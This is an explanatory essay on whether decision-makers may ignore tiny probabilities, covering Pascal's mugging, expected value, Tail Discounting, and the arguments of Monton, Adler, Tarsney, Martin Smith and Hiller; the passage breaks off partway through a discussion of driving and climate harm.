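# Ignoring Tiny Probabilities as a Heuristic, and Whether Large Institutions Should Do It Less

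## What is rounding down, and what separates an ideal rule from a heuristic?

Rounding down means treating an outcome as if its probability were zero when making a decision, without believing that the outcome is impossible. The cutoff is the probability below which a decision-maker rounds down. Most people round down many times a day. In *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality*, the philosopher Avram Hiller gives the example of going for a walk. A walker may trip and get hurt, and someone who stays at home slightly raises their risk of heart disease, but people typically disregard risks of this size.

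Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about why this is reasonable, and some think it is only a convenience. The disagreement matters most when an improbable outcome would have enormous consequences. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, an essay for charitable donors, mentions donating to avert an AI catastrophe as a real example of such a choice, though it doesn't claim that the probability of such a catastrophe is tiny.

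### Expected value and Pascal's mugging

The usual way to weigh an uncertain option is by its expected value: the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the outcomes have values v₁, v₂, … vₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A coin toss that pays $30 on heads and costs $10 on tails has an expected value of ½ × $30 − ½ × $10 = $10. Expected utility theory replaces dollars with a measure of how much the agent values each outcome, and it requires a rational agent to choose the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality", that is, of how to choose means to one's ends.

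One argument for maximising expected value is that it yields the most in the long run, because over many gambles the average winnings almost certainly come close to the expected value of each. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that this depends on which gambles a person faces. Someone who took a new one-in-a-billion gamble every day would wait, on average, about 2.7 million years for a win, so a human lifetime is too short for the argument to apply to them.

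Philosophers usually discuss the difficulty through a story from *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), in which a stranger tries to talk Blaise Pascal out of his money. In a version with round numbers, the stranger asks you for $10 today and promises to come back tomorrow with $1 trillion. You are nearly sure that he is lying. Your credence that he will pay, meaning your degree of belief as a probability, is one in a billion. One billionth of $1 trillion is $1,000, so handing over the $10 has an expected gain of $990.

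Anyone who maximises expected dollars would pay at any credence above one in 100 billion. If the victim is more sceptical, the stranger can promise more. At a credence of one in a quadrillion, an offer of $1 quintillion is again worth $1,000. Larger promises are less believable, as Rethink Priorities notes, and if the victim's credence falls tenfold each time the promise grows tenfold, the stranger gains nothing by raising it. But the original offer would still be worth $1,000, so this is no reason to refuse it.

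Another reply is that a trillion dollars is not worth a hundred billion times as much as ten dollars, because each extra dollar matters less to someone already rich. Bostrom's stranger avoids this objection by offering a thousand quadrillion happy days of life to a Pascal who values every happy day equally. This Pascal is open to fanaticism, the view that any probability, however small, can outweigh a sure good if the stakes are high enough. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a fanatic would give up a guaranteed Utopia, however good, for a minute chance of a sufficiently better Mega Utopia.

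If you round down, you refuse the deal. Suppose you treat any probability below one in 100 million as zero. The chance that the stranger is honest is one in a billion, so the trillion dollars drops out of the sum and leaves a loss of $10. A bigger promise makes no difference, because it is still multiplied by zero.

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the idea about three centuries ago for the St. Petersburg game, in which a fair coin is flipped until it lands heads and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), so the expected value is infinite. A person who ignores every outcome less likely than the first heads arriving on the fiftieth flip values the game at $50. The philosopher Bradley Monton sets his cutoff near that probability, at about one in two quadrillion.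 The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set his at one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a man of 56 dies within a day.

### What rounding down changes

The philosopher Nicholas Smith, whom Rethink Priorities quotes, describes rounding down as "treating the probabilities as zero for purposes of making the decision at hand". Rounding down doesn't change a person's beliefs, so the person who refuses the stranger still has a credence of one in a billion that the stranger would have paid.

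This matters when new evidence turns up. A credence of exactly zero can never rise, because the standard rule for learning from evidence multiplies the old credence by a factor, so zero stays zero. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, cites David Lewis's complaint that someone who starts from zero would stubbornly refuse to believe a thing whatever the evidence. Suppose your neighbour gave the stranger $10 yesterday and is a trillionaire this morning. If you had only rounded down, your credence can rise above the cutoff, and you would then count the trillion dollars in the sum again.

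There are two main ways to round down. The simpler one, which Kosonen calls Naive Discounting, drops every outcome whose probability is below the cutoff and scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one. Her Tail Discounting ranks the outcomes from worst to best and removes probability equal to the cutoff from each end. Take a raffle with a million tickets, each with a different prize from $1 to $1 million, and a cutoff of one in 100,000. Every prize has a probability of one in a million, so Naive Discounting drops them all and leaves nothing to calculate with. Tail Discounting drops only the ten smallest and ten largest prizes, so a ticket is still worth about $500,000. Pruss (2022) suggests a variant that keeps the unlikely extremes in the calculation but replaces their values with less extreme ones.

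Tail Discounting also has an odd implication. Kosonen observes that someone who already sees a fair chance of an enormous good from another source, such as heaven, may still have to pay the mugger. For that person, a thousand quadrillion happy days lies in the middle of the range of outcomes, and Tail Discounting ignores only outcomes at the extremes.

### Ideal and bounded agents

An ideal agent is an imagined decision-maker with unlimited time, memory and reasoning power. A bounded agent has limited time, attention and reasoning power, as does every person and organisation. The social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s because he wanted economists to replace their perfectly rational "economic man" with something closer to a real organism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, economic man also had perfect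 foresight. The ideal agent in the dispute over rounding down reasons without error or fatigue, but it doesn't have perfect foresight and can lack information.

An example from the statistician Leonard Savage, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows the difference between the two kinds of limit. Suppose you have to bet on a remote digit of π. An ideal agent works out the digit and bets with certainty. For you, working it out would be a waste if the computing cost more than the prize. If the bet is on the toss of a fair coin instead, the ideal agent has nothing to work out, and its credence in heads is one half, the same as yours. An ideal agent can therefore meet Pascal's mugger, arrive at a credence of one in a billion, and still need a rule for how to act on it.

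Bounded agents cannot even list every possibility, let alone assign each one a probability. Greco argues that there are so many coherent possibilities that only an ideal agent could give them all some positive probability. A poker player, for example, thinks about the 52 standard cards and leaves out the chance that an opponent holds a "countess of clovers". Savage called such a simplified problem a "small world". He thought it beyond human power to plan even a picnic with every contingency in view.

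On Greco's account, ignoring a possibility also looks closer to disbelieving it than Smith's phrase suggests. The probabilities inside a small world must sum to one, so anything the player left out has a probability of zero there, even if the player didn't mean to rule it out. For Greco, being open-minded means being ready to switch to another small world when something unforeseen happens. Unlike the poker player, the mugger's victim has heard the offer and assigned it a probability, so the victim can't claim that the possibility never came to mind.

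### A standard and a procedure

A decision rule can serve as a standard for which choice is right or as a procedure for making the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Peano's axioms determine which sums are correct, but they are not a guide to teaching children to add, and a good curriculum depends on what children can manage.

Utilitarians have long made the same distinction in ethics. Hiller quotes Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that no one should expect people to go through the utilitarian calculation "previously to every moral judgment", although they may have it "always kept in view". Two centuries later, R. M. Hare described two levels of moral thinking. People make ordinary decisions at an intuitive level, using habit and simple rules, and move to a critical level only when they need to. Hiller treats small risks similarly.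 The expected harm from the greenhouse gases emitted by boiling a kettle still counts against doing it, but it is reasonable to make tea without thinking about that harm.

Rounding down can serve as an ideal rule or as a heuristic. Suppose two people refuse Pascal's mugger. The first treats the cutoff as the standard for choosing well and thinks refusing was right. The second accepts expected value as the standard and uses the cutoff as a heuristic, a simplified decision rule for cases where the full calculation is impossible or would take too much effort. If one in a billion was the right credence and dollars are what matters, the second person has to admit that refusing was a mistake that lost $990 in expectation.

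Defenders of the heuristic view also can't easily appeal to the effort of calculating, because the sum takes a few seconds. They can defend a general habit of rejecting offers like the mugger's without examining them, because nobody has time to work out a serious credence for every stranger's story. So the heuristic view fits the many small risks of ordinary life better than it fits Pascal's mugging, the case that first interested philosophers in cutoffs.

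### Three reasons for rounding down

Some philosophers think that rounding down is rational even for an ideal agent who knows the odds exactly. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, holds that such an agent should round down, while Smith holds only that they may. Monton's main reason is that a person lives only once. Rethink Priorities illustrates the point with a choice between a sure $990 and a gamble that pays $1 million with a probability of one in a thousand and otherwise loses $10. The gamble's expected value is one cent higher. Someone who could take the gamble millions of times would do well to take it, but someone who can take it only once will almost certainly lose $10. On this view, it can be rational to care about what will probably happen as well as the average over all possible outcomes.

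A quite different reason for rounding down is that it saves decision costs, the time, money and attention spent on deciding. Thorstad, in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, compares thinking with travel. You could walk from Oxford to London, but doing so might be irrational because it would use up time and energy that you need for other things. A long calculation can be irrational for the same reason. An ideal agent has no decision costs. The legal scholar Matthew Adler thinks that bounded rationality is the only possible justification for a cutoff, so he concludes that a fully rational policymaker would not have one.

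The problem may instead lie in the evidence. Evidence resolution is how far apart two probabilities must be for us to distinguish them using the available evidence. Rethink Priorities defends rounding down by arguing that evidence is usually too coarse to support very small probability estimates. For example, whether to pay the mugger depends on whether the chance that he is honest is above or below one in 100 billion, and no amount of ordinary experience with strangers can settle that.

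Writers often do not separate these reasons. Monton appeals both to the fact that each person lives only once and to the vagueness of tiny probabilities, which he attributes partly to the limits of human minds. The reasons have different implications for actors of different sizes. If a cutoff is rational for ideal agents, it applies to a person and a government alike. If it saves time and effort, it may be harder to justify for an actor with the resources to do more analysis. If it rests on imprecise evidence, it should change only if the extra analysis makes the evidence more precise.

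## Would an ideally rational agent ignore tiny probabilities?

Anyone who thinks an ideal agent may round down needs a reason other than saving time or effort. Nicholas Smith offered one in 2014, in defence of what he calls the principle of rationally negligible probabilities. The principle holds that every gamble has a cutoff probability above zero, and that an agent can ignore all outcomes less likely than the cutoff and still decide fully rationally. The cutoff can differ from one gamble to the next. An agent who counts every outcome is also rational, because the principle permits ignoring unlikely outcomes but doesn't require it.

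### The argument from tolerance

Nicholas Smith argues that an agent should take account of a gamble's possible outcomes, but that she meets this standard if she ignores only those below some small positive probability. He thinks decision-making is a practical activity like any other, and no standard for practical work can demand infinite precision. Each standard has a tolerance, and work within the tolerance meets the standard in full. For example, a carpenter who has to cut a shelf one metre long has done the job properly if it comes out a tenth of a millimetre short. Smith had in mind games with infinitely many outcomes, such as the St. Petersburg game.

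But a tolerance usually limits the size of an error. The short shelf is nearly the right length, whereas ignoring an improbable outcome can change an option's expected value by any amount. Ignoring a one-in-a-billion chance of $1 trillion turns the mugger's offer from an expected gain of $990 into a loss of $10. If the tolerance applied to expected value, an agent could ignore an outcome only when its probability multiplied by its stakes was small, so the trillion dollars would still count. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that some risk analysts do use this test. So Nicholas Smith needs a further reason for applying the tolerance to the probability alone.

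### Living only once

Monton's argument that a person lives only once could provide that reason. A lifetime is too short for one-in-a-billion gambles to average out, so someone who kept taking them would almost certainly lose every one. On Monton's view, it is rational for her to care about how her life will probably go rather than about the average of all the ways it could go.

This is a good reason to be cautious about gambles, but not clearly a reason for a cutoff. Someone who stakes her savings on a one-in-ten chance also lives only once, and nobody thinks she should treat one in ten as zero. The argument gives no reason why an outcome's weight should drop to zero below some probability instead of shrinking gradually.

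The case for ignoring tiny probabilities is also weaker for a decision-maker who faces the same kind of gamble many times. A regulator that allows a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 300 million people should expect about 300 deaths, even though each person lives only once. The case is weaker here because of the number of gambles, and this would be true even if the regulator had no analysts.

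### Ignoring the abnormal instead of the improbable

Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, also thinks that ignoring small risks belongs in a theory of ideal decision-making, but he doesn't think low probability is what makes a risk negligible. He compares two ways of getting painkillers for a friend with a headache. You could drive to the pharmacy, with a very small chance of killing someone on the way. Or you could get the painkillers by subjecting an innocent person to a lottery that kills them if the one marked ticket is drawn from a barrel of blanks. Most people would drive but refuse the lottery, however many blank tickets there were. With enough blanks, though, the lottery is less likely to kill anyone than the drive is, so any probability cutoff that lets you ignore the risk from driving would also let you ignore the risk from the lottery.

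Martin Smith's solution is to ignore abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation if they happened. A death on the way to the pharmacy would need one, such as failed brakes or a driver who lost consciousness, but the draw of the marked ticket would not, since some ticket had to come out of the barrel. The agent ranks outcomes by how much explanation they would need, given her evidence, ignores those above a chosen rank, and weighs the rest by their probabilities as usual. As in Nicholas Smith's theory, she may also choose to count every outcome.

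Martin Smith's case for ignoring some remote possibilities does not rest mainly on convenience. *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* gives the example of choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one passes some diplomatic buildings, so driving there carries a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and indirectly starting a nuclear war. Nuclear war is so bad that this small chance could outweigh differences in distance and price. Smith thinks that reason does not require anyone to choose a shop on this basis, even if including the war in the calculation took no effort.

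The example will not persuade someone who already accepts expected value. They can say that the choice looks absurd only because people are bad at imagining billions of deaths, or because nobody has good grounds for thinking that taking one road is more likely to cause a war than taking the other. If the probabilities really do differ, they will accept that driving to the other shop is the right choice.

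### Adler's case against cutoffs

Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, argues that cutoffs have no basis in ideal moral theory. He imagines an official who reasons perfectly at no cost and always tries to do what morality requires, but who doesn't know everything. If morality is about promoting people's welfare, this official should choose the policy with the highest expected welfare. For any policy A and any possible outcome O, such as a flood, expected welfare splits into two parts:

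EW(A) = P(O) × EW(A if O happens) + (1 − P(O)) × EW(A if O does not happen)

Here P(O) is the probability of the flood if the official chooses A. As P(O) falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the flood counts for less, but it never stops counting. Even if a rule with a cutoff agreed with the formula nearly every time, an ideal official would have no use for it, because she can work out the exact answer without spending time or money. Adler allows that a cutoff might be justified for real officials, whose analysis takes time and money.

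A cutoff can also lead an official to choose what everyone she serves would reject. Suppose all of a town's residents have the same values and beliefs. There is a one-in-two-million chance of a flood that each of them would pay $10 million to avoid. A drain that would prevent it costs each resident $1 and is worth $5 to each in expectation, so they all want it. An official with a cutoff of one in a million ignores the flood and refuses to build the drain. Adler shows that some case like this exists for any cutoff that treats low probabilities as zero. He conjectures that the same is true of every decision procedure that includes a low-probability threshold.

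Both arguments assume that expected utility theory is the right account of choice under uncertainty. Adler acknowledges this, saying that no real competitor has emerged for people who judge actions by their consequences. Monton and Martin Smith have since proposed competitors. If Monton is right, the residents of the town may also round down, in which case they don't want the drain and the official has given them what they prefer. So Adler shows that a cutoff cannot be part of expected utility theory, which defenders of cutoffs already accept, but not that they are wrong to reject the theory.

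### Rights and contracts

Adler argues against a cutoff even in a theory of rights, where it might seem more plausible. With a cutoff, I would wrong you by putting you at risk only if the risk was above a certain level, which would explain why I may drive past your house. In Adler's game of Russian roulette, I set off a device next to you for thrills, and it has a one-in-ten-million chance of exploding. If it explodes and kills you, I have surely wronged you, though people accept many far larger risks on the road. Adler thinks driving is permissible because it has benefits, and the low probability of an accident is not enough by itself.

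In his example, a factory can switch to a dirtier process that saves $70 million a year and causes ten more deaths. If preventing a death is worth $6 million, the deaths cost $60 million, so the benefits are only slightly larger than the harm. A believer in rights would forbid the switch because the benefits should be many times larger. If the process were a hundred times safer for the same savings, the benefits would be more than a hundred times the harm, and the switch might be acceptable. Now suppose the original risks and savings are both a hundred times smaller. Nobody faces a risk of death above one in a million, but the factory is again imposing risks on people for almost no net benefit. Adler thinks this is still wrong, but a cutoff of one in a million would permit it.

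Under contract theories of morality, policies or rules are justified if people would agree to them in a hypothetical bargain. Bargainers who maximise their own expected utility would not use a cutoff below which they ignore probabilities. John Rawls thought they would instead pick the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This is even further from rounding tiny probabilities down to zero, because the worst outcome counts in full however improbable it is. Adler leaves open what altruistic bargainers would do, and whether people choosing general rules would want a cutoff in them.

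### Three tests that do not assume expected utility

Lundgren and Stefánsson raise an objection that even someone who rejects expected utility theory has to answer. A committee is choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will visit is below the cutoff, someone who rounds down has to regard the paints as equally good. But the safe paint is at least as good whatever happens, and better if such a child comes. It therefore statewise dominates the other paint, and very few decision theorists think it can be rational to choose a dominated option.

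Defenders of cutoffs can fix this with a tie-break. Martin Smith suggests that when two options are equal once the agent ignores the negligible risks, she should count those risks again and choose the option with the higher expected utility, which means buying the safe paint. He also considers accepting the objection, on the grounds that an agent who is allowed to ignore a risk is allowed to treat the two paints as equivalent.

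The tie-break applies only when the two paints are otherwise equal. If the dangerous paint is one cent cheaper, an agent who rounds the risk down to zero will buy it. Neither paint dominates the other in this case, because the dangerous one is slightly better as long as the child stays away. Defenders of rounding down will say that a negligible risk is simply one you may give up a cent to avoid but don't have to.

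That reply is harder to accept when both options are long shots. Suppose a donor has to fund one of two research projects, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a cure. One cure would save ten people and the other would save ten million. If the donor's cutoff is one in 100 million, she treats both projects as certain failures. Under the tie-break, she should fund the project that could save ten million people, but if the other project costs a dollar less, she has to fund that one instead. Treating the probabilities as zero removes the information she needs to see that one project is far better.

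The risks an agent may ignore under a cutoff also depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Martin Smith imagines that he wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls. Half of those houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, and the two kinds are equally harmful. His cutoff is one in 15,000. If he counts "asbestos" as one outcome, he has to take it into account. If he counts the two colours separately, each has a probability of one in 20,000 and he may ignore both. Dividing the outcomes as finely as possible doesn't help, because he could describe the dust from ordinary plaster in so much detail that every possible result of drilling fell below the cutoff.

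Martin Smith's own theory avoids this problem. Finding asbestos at all is exactly as abnormal as finding whichever colour would be less abnormal, so someone who must consider asbestos must also consider at least one of the colours. But the same feature causes another problem. Smith describes a damaged building whose roof rests on 20 supports and will collapse if any one of them fails. Suppose that each support has a 1% chance of failing and that a failure would be abnormal. The chance of a collapse is then about 18%, but a collapse is no more normal than the failure of a single support. The theory could therefore let someone move in without considering that the roof might collapse. Smith leaves this problem open.

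Tail Discounting, which removes the best and worst outcomes up to a fixed total probability, handles the asbestos correctly because it ranks outcomes by their value and the two colours are equally bad. It doesn't help when the risk is spread over many separate decisions. Suppose ten million decisions each expose one person to a chemical that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing them. Someone who looks at each decision alone and ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 will ignore the risk every time. But on average ten people will die, and the chance that nobody dies is about one in 22,000.

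The obvious answer is to evaluate all the decisions together, which an ideal agent can do more easily than a person can. But Lundgren and Stefánsson doubt that this kind of splitting is a problem only for limited minds. To know whether a new chemical's risk is negligible, a regulator would have to know which other chemicals people will introduce later, and it couldn't work that out even with perfect reasoning. They conclude that cutoffs are of doubtful use to bounded agents and have no place in ideal rationality.

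### Tarsney's middle position

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, who also considers agents without cognitive limitations, reached a different conclusion in 2026. He argues that such agents can rationally hold a range of attitudes to tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes, but not the most extreme ones on either side.

He considers two arguments that an ideal agent has to be a fanatic. The simpler one moves from a sure good to a long shot in small steps. It seems reasonable to accept a slightly lower chance of winning for a much better prize. Suppose you will always accept a 1% cut in your chances if the prize improves enough. After about 2,060 such trades, you have exchanged a certainty for a one-in-a-billion chance. If each trade was an improvement, the long shot must be better than the sure thing. To avoid this result, you have to refuse one of the trades, even though each one looks good.

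The other argument appeals to fairness between individuals. Suppose a million groups of people are in danger, and you can either save one group, chosen at random, or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving them all. Each person's chance of surviving is the same either way, so the two options can seem equally good. With enough groups, the same reasoning would make an arbitrarily small chance of saving them all as good as saving one for certain.

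Tarsney rejects the principle behind this argument, that two options are equally good if they give every individual the same prospects. In his counterexample, humanity can escape a doomed Earth in one of two spaceships. One will work only if a theory of physics is true on which the universe is full of other civilisations. The other will work only if an equally likely theory is true, on which the universe is otherwise empty. Every individual has the same prospects with either ship. Tarsney still thinks it is reasonable to build the ship that works in the empty universe, because intelligent life is then likely to survive somewhere. So it can be rational to care about how the world as a whole turns out, and especially about avoiding the worst outcomes.

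He then argues that fanaticism is irrational. A fanatic will give up a sure prize for any chance of a better one, however small, if the better prize is good enough. It is therefore possible to design a coin-flipping game, similar to the St. Petersburg game, that a fanatic would rather play than receive any of its possible prizes. Suppose she must choose between two better versions of this game, a middle one and a best one. Every prize is larger in the best version than in the middle one, but after seeing what she has won in the best version, she may swap it for a new play of the original game. She will want to swap whatever she wins. She foresees this, so she chooses the middle version to avoid ending up with the original. She is then certain to win a smaller prize than if she had chosen the best version and kept the result.

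Tarsney thinks this counts heavily, but not decisively, against fanaticism. The game needs infinitely many possible prizes, and a fanatic could say that even perfectly rational agents sometimes do badly when infinities are involved. Someone already convinced by the arguments for fanaticism might accept this result.

The opposite extreme fails for a different reason. Most real long shots slightly change an existing probability, rather than offering a choice between certainty and a tiny chance. A voter slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning, and a donor might reduce a substantial risk of human extinction by a tiny amount. Someone who finds it fanatical to pursue a one-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit will probably feel the same about raising the chance from 50% to 50.0001%. To respect that intuition fully, they would have to ignore tiny differences in probability as well as tiny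 probabilities. Tail Discounting doesn't ignore tiny differences in the middle of the range, because they aren't in either tail.

Ignoring tiny differences in probability can make your preferences circular. Suppose that you will receive one of a million envelopes at random, each containing $1 million. I offer to add $1 to every envelope and take $1 million out of the first. You gain a dollar for certain and increase your chance of a large loss by one in a million. If you ignore differences that small, you accept. I then make the same offer for each of the other envelopes in turn. By the end, every envelope has gained $1 million and lost $1 million, so you are back where you started, although you strictly preferred each step to the one before. Tarsney thinks that such preferences are irrational. He admits that the circle can be very long when the cutoff is very small, which makes it hard to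 exploit.

Between the extremes, he thinks an ideal agent may give tiny probabilities only limited weight. One way is to have a bounded utility function, which sets a ceiling on the value of any outcome. If the ceiling is 100 units above your present position, a one-in-a-billion chance of anything is worth at most a ten-millionth of a unit. You can refuse the mugger whatever he promises, if your $10 is worth more than that to you. An ideal agent may also have gaps in her preferences, so that she hasn't settled in advance how far she would follow expected value.

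### What this does to the claim that cutoffs are only heuristics

Adler's position combines two claims, that ideal agents give every probability its full weight in expected value and that they never use a cutoff. If Tarsney is right, the first is false. His argument does less to undermine the second, because a bounded utility function limits how much an improbable outcome can matter without setting its probability to zero. The donor with two long-shot projects can therefore still tell that one is better, unless the outcomes are so good that their utilities are close to the upper bound.

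Tarsney also requires ideal agents to respect stochastic dominance, which means preferring one option to another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. Plain rounding down violates this requirement in the playground case. Tail Discounting can satisfy it with a tie-break, but an agent who uses Tail Discounting can still accept a sequence of trades that leaves them worse off, and Tarsney doesn't settle whether that rules it out.

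A cutoff may therefore still be only a heuristic, but it need not be a shortcut to maximising expected value. On the usual heuristic view, someone who refuses the mugger must accept that she lost $990 in expectation. If her ideal is instead to maximise a bounded utility function, refusing may have been the right choice, and the cutoff was a quick way to reach it.

This freedom is smaller in practice than it looks. Tarsney points out that someone who wants to do good impartially is very uncertain about how much good the world contains, including the welfare of past people and animals. Suppose this uncertainty spans about a billion lives' worth of value. Saving one life for certain then raises the chance that the world's total value passes any given level by at most about one in a billion. A two-in-a-billion chance of an astronomically large benefit can raise it by more. If extreme totals are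 not too improbable, the long shot gives a better chance of passing whatever level of value we pick. It then stochastically dominates the sure thing, and even an agent with a bounded utility function has to choose it.

The threshold in this argument is roughly the sure benefit divided by the spread of the background uncertainty. At probabilities below it, the agent may refuse the long shot however high the stakes. Tarsney thinks that donations to reduce the risk of human extinction probably fall above the threshold, though his estimates lie on both sides of it. He doesn't think the same of wearing full protective equipment to work every day in case you are carrying a pathogen that could end humanity. The argument also depends on adding up everyone's welfare impartially, so it hardly applies to a person deciding what to do with their own $10.

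### Ideal discounting and richer actors

If ideal agents may discount tiny probabilities, an actor with more resources has no general duty to discount them less. Suppose a government spends a year studying a threat and confirms that its probability is one in a billion, while a citizen reaches the same figure in an afternoon. On Adler's view, the government should now give that probability its full weight, because it has already done the analysis. On the views of Monton, Tarsney and both Smiths, the government has learned how likely the threat is, but this gives it no duty to weigh the threat by its expected value. Two equally well-informed governments could treat the threat differently and both be rational. When stochastic dominance requires a government to take a long shot, it also requires a citizen with the same aims and options to take it.

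## How can limited time and attention justify ignoring them?

Limited time and ability give people reasons to ignore tiny probabilities, and these reasons don't apply to ideal agents. Thorstad gives three reasons why simplified rules can be rational for people. First, nobody can have a duty to do reasoning that is beyond them. Second, even reasoning they can do takes effort, and a simple rule often gives nearly as accurate an answer with much less. Third, simple rules sometimes do better than complicated ones, which can follow accidental patterns in past data. Most of the case for ignoring tiny probabilities rests on the first two reasons.

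### Nobody can consider everything

To calculate expected welfare exactly, an official would need a probability for every possible world, meaning every possible complete history of the universe. Adler points out that no human brain can store even one such history, so officials have to work with simplified descriptions. Economists who study taxation, for example, often treat a person's welfare as depending only on consumption and leisure, which leaves out things like health and friendships.

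Officials also have to simplify their theories of how the world works. Someone regulating a toxic chemical needs to know how quickly the harm rises with the dose. The curve relating dose to harm could have infinitely many shapes, and a reasonable scientist would give some probability to a very large number of them. In practice, a careful analyst averages over only a few, weighting each by its probability. Adler concludes that any analysis of this kind must have a cutoff for improbable theories.

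Greco reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how people learn from evidence. He starts from the philosopher Gilbert Harman's argument that reasoning with probabilities quickly becomes too complicated for finite beings. Thirty yes-or-no questions have over a billion possible combinations of answers, and a complete set of beliefs has to give each combination a probability. In 1990 the computer scientist George Cooper proved that updating such probabilities exactly is "NP-hard", which means roughly that any method is likely to be too slow to be practical on some large problems.

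Approximate methods are much faster, and Greco is happy for people to use them, but someone still has to decide which possibilities to include. Greco argues that reserving 1% of your probability for "something else" won't help you choose, because you can't say how well any option would turn out if something you had never thought of happened. Even the possibilities on your list leave out details that could change the outcome. For example, a poker player can call a bet with the best cards and still lose because the opponent gets angry and shoots them.

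Greco therefore divides a decision into two stages, choosing a small world to think about and then working out what to do in it. He uses a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about three robots to show how hard the first stage is. The first robot has to get its spare battery out of a room that contains a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. Its designers then build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its plans. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting on another proof, when the bomb explodes. They design a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences. It sits outside the room, listing thousands of consequences to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

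A cutoff can fail in the same way as the third robot. If you have to carefully estimate every outcome's probability before deciding whether to ignore it, you have already done much of the work. A cutoff saves effort only if you can quickly see that an outcome is improbable, or if the time-consuming part of the analysis comes after you have estimated its probability.

Having to leave things out also doesn't show that we should leave out whatever is improbable. The second robot wasted its time on consequences that were certain but didn't matter. Greco proposes no numerical cutoff, and Savage thought that choosing a small world might always be a matter of judgement and experience. Anyone defending a cutoff must therefore also show that dropping improbable outcomes saves a lot of work and does little damage.

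### How a cutoff shrinks the calculation

Adler describes several ways a cutoff saves work, one of which is dropping improbable theories. Suppose an official studying a chemical considers three theories of its toxicity, four levels of exposure and five possible sizes for the exposed population. The official must evaluate 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 combinations for each policy. A fourth, improbable theory says that the harm also depends on which of six age groups a person is in. If the official includes it and specifies the age group in every case, the number of combinations rises to 4 × 4 × 5 × 6 = 480, so ignoring that one theory removes seven-eighths of the work.

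Another way is to drop improbable outcomes and scale up the remaining probabilities, as in Naive Discounting. Suppose a town has these chances of flooding next year:

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 90% | $0 | $0 |
| Small flood | 9% | $1 million | $90,000 |
| Large flood | 0.99% | $20 million | $198,000 |
| Extreme flood | 0.01% | $30 million | $3,000 |

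The full expected loss is $291,000. With a cutoff of one in 1,000, the official ignores the extreme flood and gets about $288,000, an error of 1%. That error could be acceptable if working out the damage from an extreme flood would take an engineer several weeks. But if an extreme flood would cost $1 billion, it would add $100,000 to the expected loss, and the cutoff would leave out about a quarter of the total while saving the same amount of work.

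A cutoff can also work as a screening test. An agency first estimates the risk to the most exposed person and carries out a full analysis only if that risk is above the cutoff. Otherwise, it uses a simpler rule, such as choosing the least burdensome policy. Suppose a full analysis costs $1 million, the risk estimate $100,000 and applying the simpler rule $50,000. Fully analysing 100 chemicals would cost $100 million. If 60 of them fall below the cutoff, screening reduces the total to $53 million. If only five do, screening raises it to just over $105 million, because the agency pays for 100 risk estimates and avoids only five full analyses.

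A cutoff is justified only if the work it saves is worth more than the mistakes it causes. Saving work is not enough, because, as Adler says, an official could save even more by flipping a coin for every decision. Ignoring every hazard that gives nobody more than a one-in-ten chance of cancer would also save work, but the results would be disastrous. Adler thinks that the savings probably do outweigh the mistakes for some cutoffs, but that nobody has a good method for identifying them, partly because checking a cutoff can take more work than doing the full analysis.

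### Hiller's Principle of Comparable Disregard

Hiller uses a puzzle about careers to arrive at a rule that doesn't require a numerical cutoff. Someone can't decide whether to become a lawyer or a philosopher, and then learns that lawyers earn slightly more than she thought. She will probably still be undecided, even though she would prefer the better-paid legal career to the same career with lower pay. Some philosophers conclude that careers like these can't be ranked on a single scale. Hiller thinks she is comparing two rough pictures, "life as a lawyer" and "life as a philosopher". Both pictures already leave out details that matter more than a small difference in pay, so she has no reason to revise one of them to include it.

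He generalises this into the Principle of Comparable Disregard. If you are already rationally ignoring one consideration when you make a rough judgement, it is rational to ignore others that carry equal or less weight. For example, if someone making tea can reasonably ignore the small risk of scalding themselves, they can also ignore the harm from the kettle's emissions, provided that this harm weighs no more than the risk.

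The principle applies only when you are already ignoring something reasonably, and Hiller accepts that people need other principles to determine when that is. He also warns that using it repeatedly can lead to mistakes, because you could ignore a series of small considerations that together make a moral difference.

Hiller's main test case is driving. People usually decide whether to drive somewhere without thinking about the chance of a fatal crash. If this is reasonable, and if the climate harm from driving matters less than the danger of a crash, drivers may also ignore the climate harm. Hiller compares the two using American figures. In 2019 there were about 1.11 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. The average car emits about 404 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, or 40,400 tonnes over 100 million miles.

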